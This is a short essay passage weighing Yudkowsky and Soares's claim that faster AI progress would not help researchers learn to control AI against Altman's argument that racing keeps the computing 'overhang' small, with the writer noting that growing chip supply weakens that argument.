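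Yudkowsky and Soares also argue on their website that faster progress would not help researchers learn to control AI, because nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably care about what its designers want. If that work has to be done in sequence, having more models in less time will not speed it up much. The disagreement is about what researchers learn from each new model, and someone who thinks safety methods come mostly from studying real systems has more reason to want those systems early.

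The website calls Altman's argument hollow because he went on to build far more computing hardware. His failure to follow the argument does not refute it. But the hardware he built does point to a weakness in the argument, because racing would keep the overhang small only if the supply of chips stayed the same, and successful AI models attract the money that pays for more chips.
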